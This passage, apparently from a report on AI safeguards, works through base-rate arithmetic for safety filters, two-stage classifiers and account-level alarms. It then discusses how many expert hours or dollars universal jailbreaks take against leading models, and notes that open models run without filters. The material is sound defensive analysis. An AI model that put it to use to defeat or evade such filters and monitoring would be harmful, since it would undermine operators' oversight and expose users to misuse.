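|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
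| Hostile | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Total | 1,000,010 | | about 1,010 |

Suppose a filter checks the replies to 10 hostile requests and 1 million harmless ones. If it flags 95 percent of the hostile ones and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,010 alarms on average, of which only 9.5, or 0.94 percent, will be correct. The filter is very accurate on each kind of request, but harmless requests are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent would raise the share of correct alarms to only 1.9 percent. If there were 10,000 hostile requests instead of 10, about 90 percent of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

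What the operator does after an alarm therefore matters. If the filter just stops the reply, about 1,000 people in a million are mildly inconvenienced. If the operator closes every account that sets off an alarm, about 105 harmless users lose their accounts for each hostile user who does.

The same arithmetic shows why a two-stage filter works. If the first check flags 5.5 percent of a million requests, it flags 55,000, nearly all of them harmless. Refusing them all would be unacceptable, but the first check only passes them to a second, more careful one. It can therefore use little compute and flag too many requests, as long as it misses few hostile ones.

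Someone who keeps trying will eventually get past a filter that detects 95 percent of attempts, but if the attempts are independent, they will set off 19 alarms on average before the first success. An operator can look for accounts with many alarms, which are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. But false alarms are also concentrated among certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher might set it off repeatedly.

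### Expert time as a measure of cost

If every filter can be beaten, it is useful to measure how much work that takes. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but the time needed varied widely. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first with a publicly known method. Defeating the second required a new method and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

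This is good evidence that safeguards can become much harder to beat, but not that all of them have. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's attack team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. Progress in one area has not made later systems safe in others. In 2026, the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

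The number of hours a breach takes depends on who is attacking and how the hours are counted. In the test of Anthropic's last system, the attackers spent 1,736 hours in total for one serious breach, but the successful attack took 30 hours to find. The first number is closer to the time a group would need if it doesn't know which of its members will succeed. The institute's figures are for a few specialists, and it expects a novice to take far longer. But once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes if the company hasn't yet fixed the weakness.

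The dollar costs of attacking different models are easier to compare when the same automated search is used on all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes such a test, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran on four leading models in July 2026. Its software combined known techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for each above $14,200.

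These prices apply to FAR.AI's own search, and a skilled attacker who learned from each reply could probably succeed for less. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked the automatic grader against human judgments and found that it had missed 21 of 85 harmful replies from Gemini, so the true price for that model may be even lower. The prices also reflect all of each company's safeguards together, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from filters and how much from refusal training.

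All these difficulties apply only if the attacker has to go through the company's service. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, as the researchers did when they forced strings from Vicuna and Llama 2.
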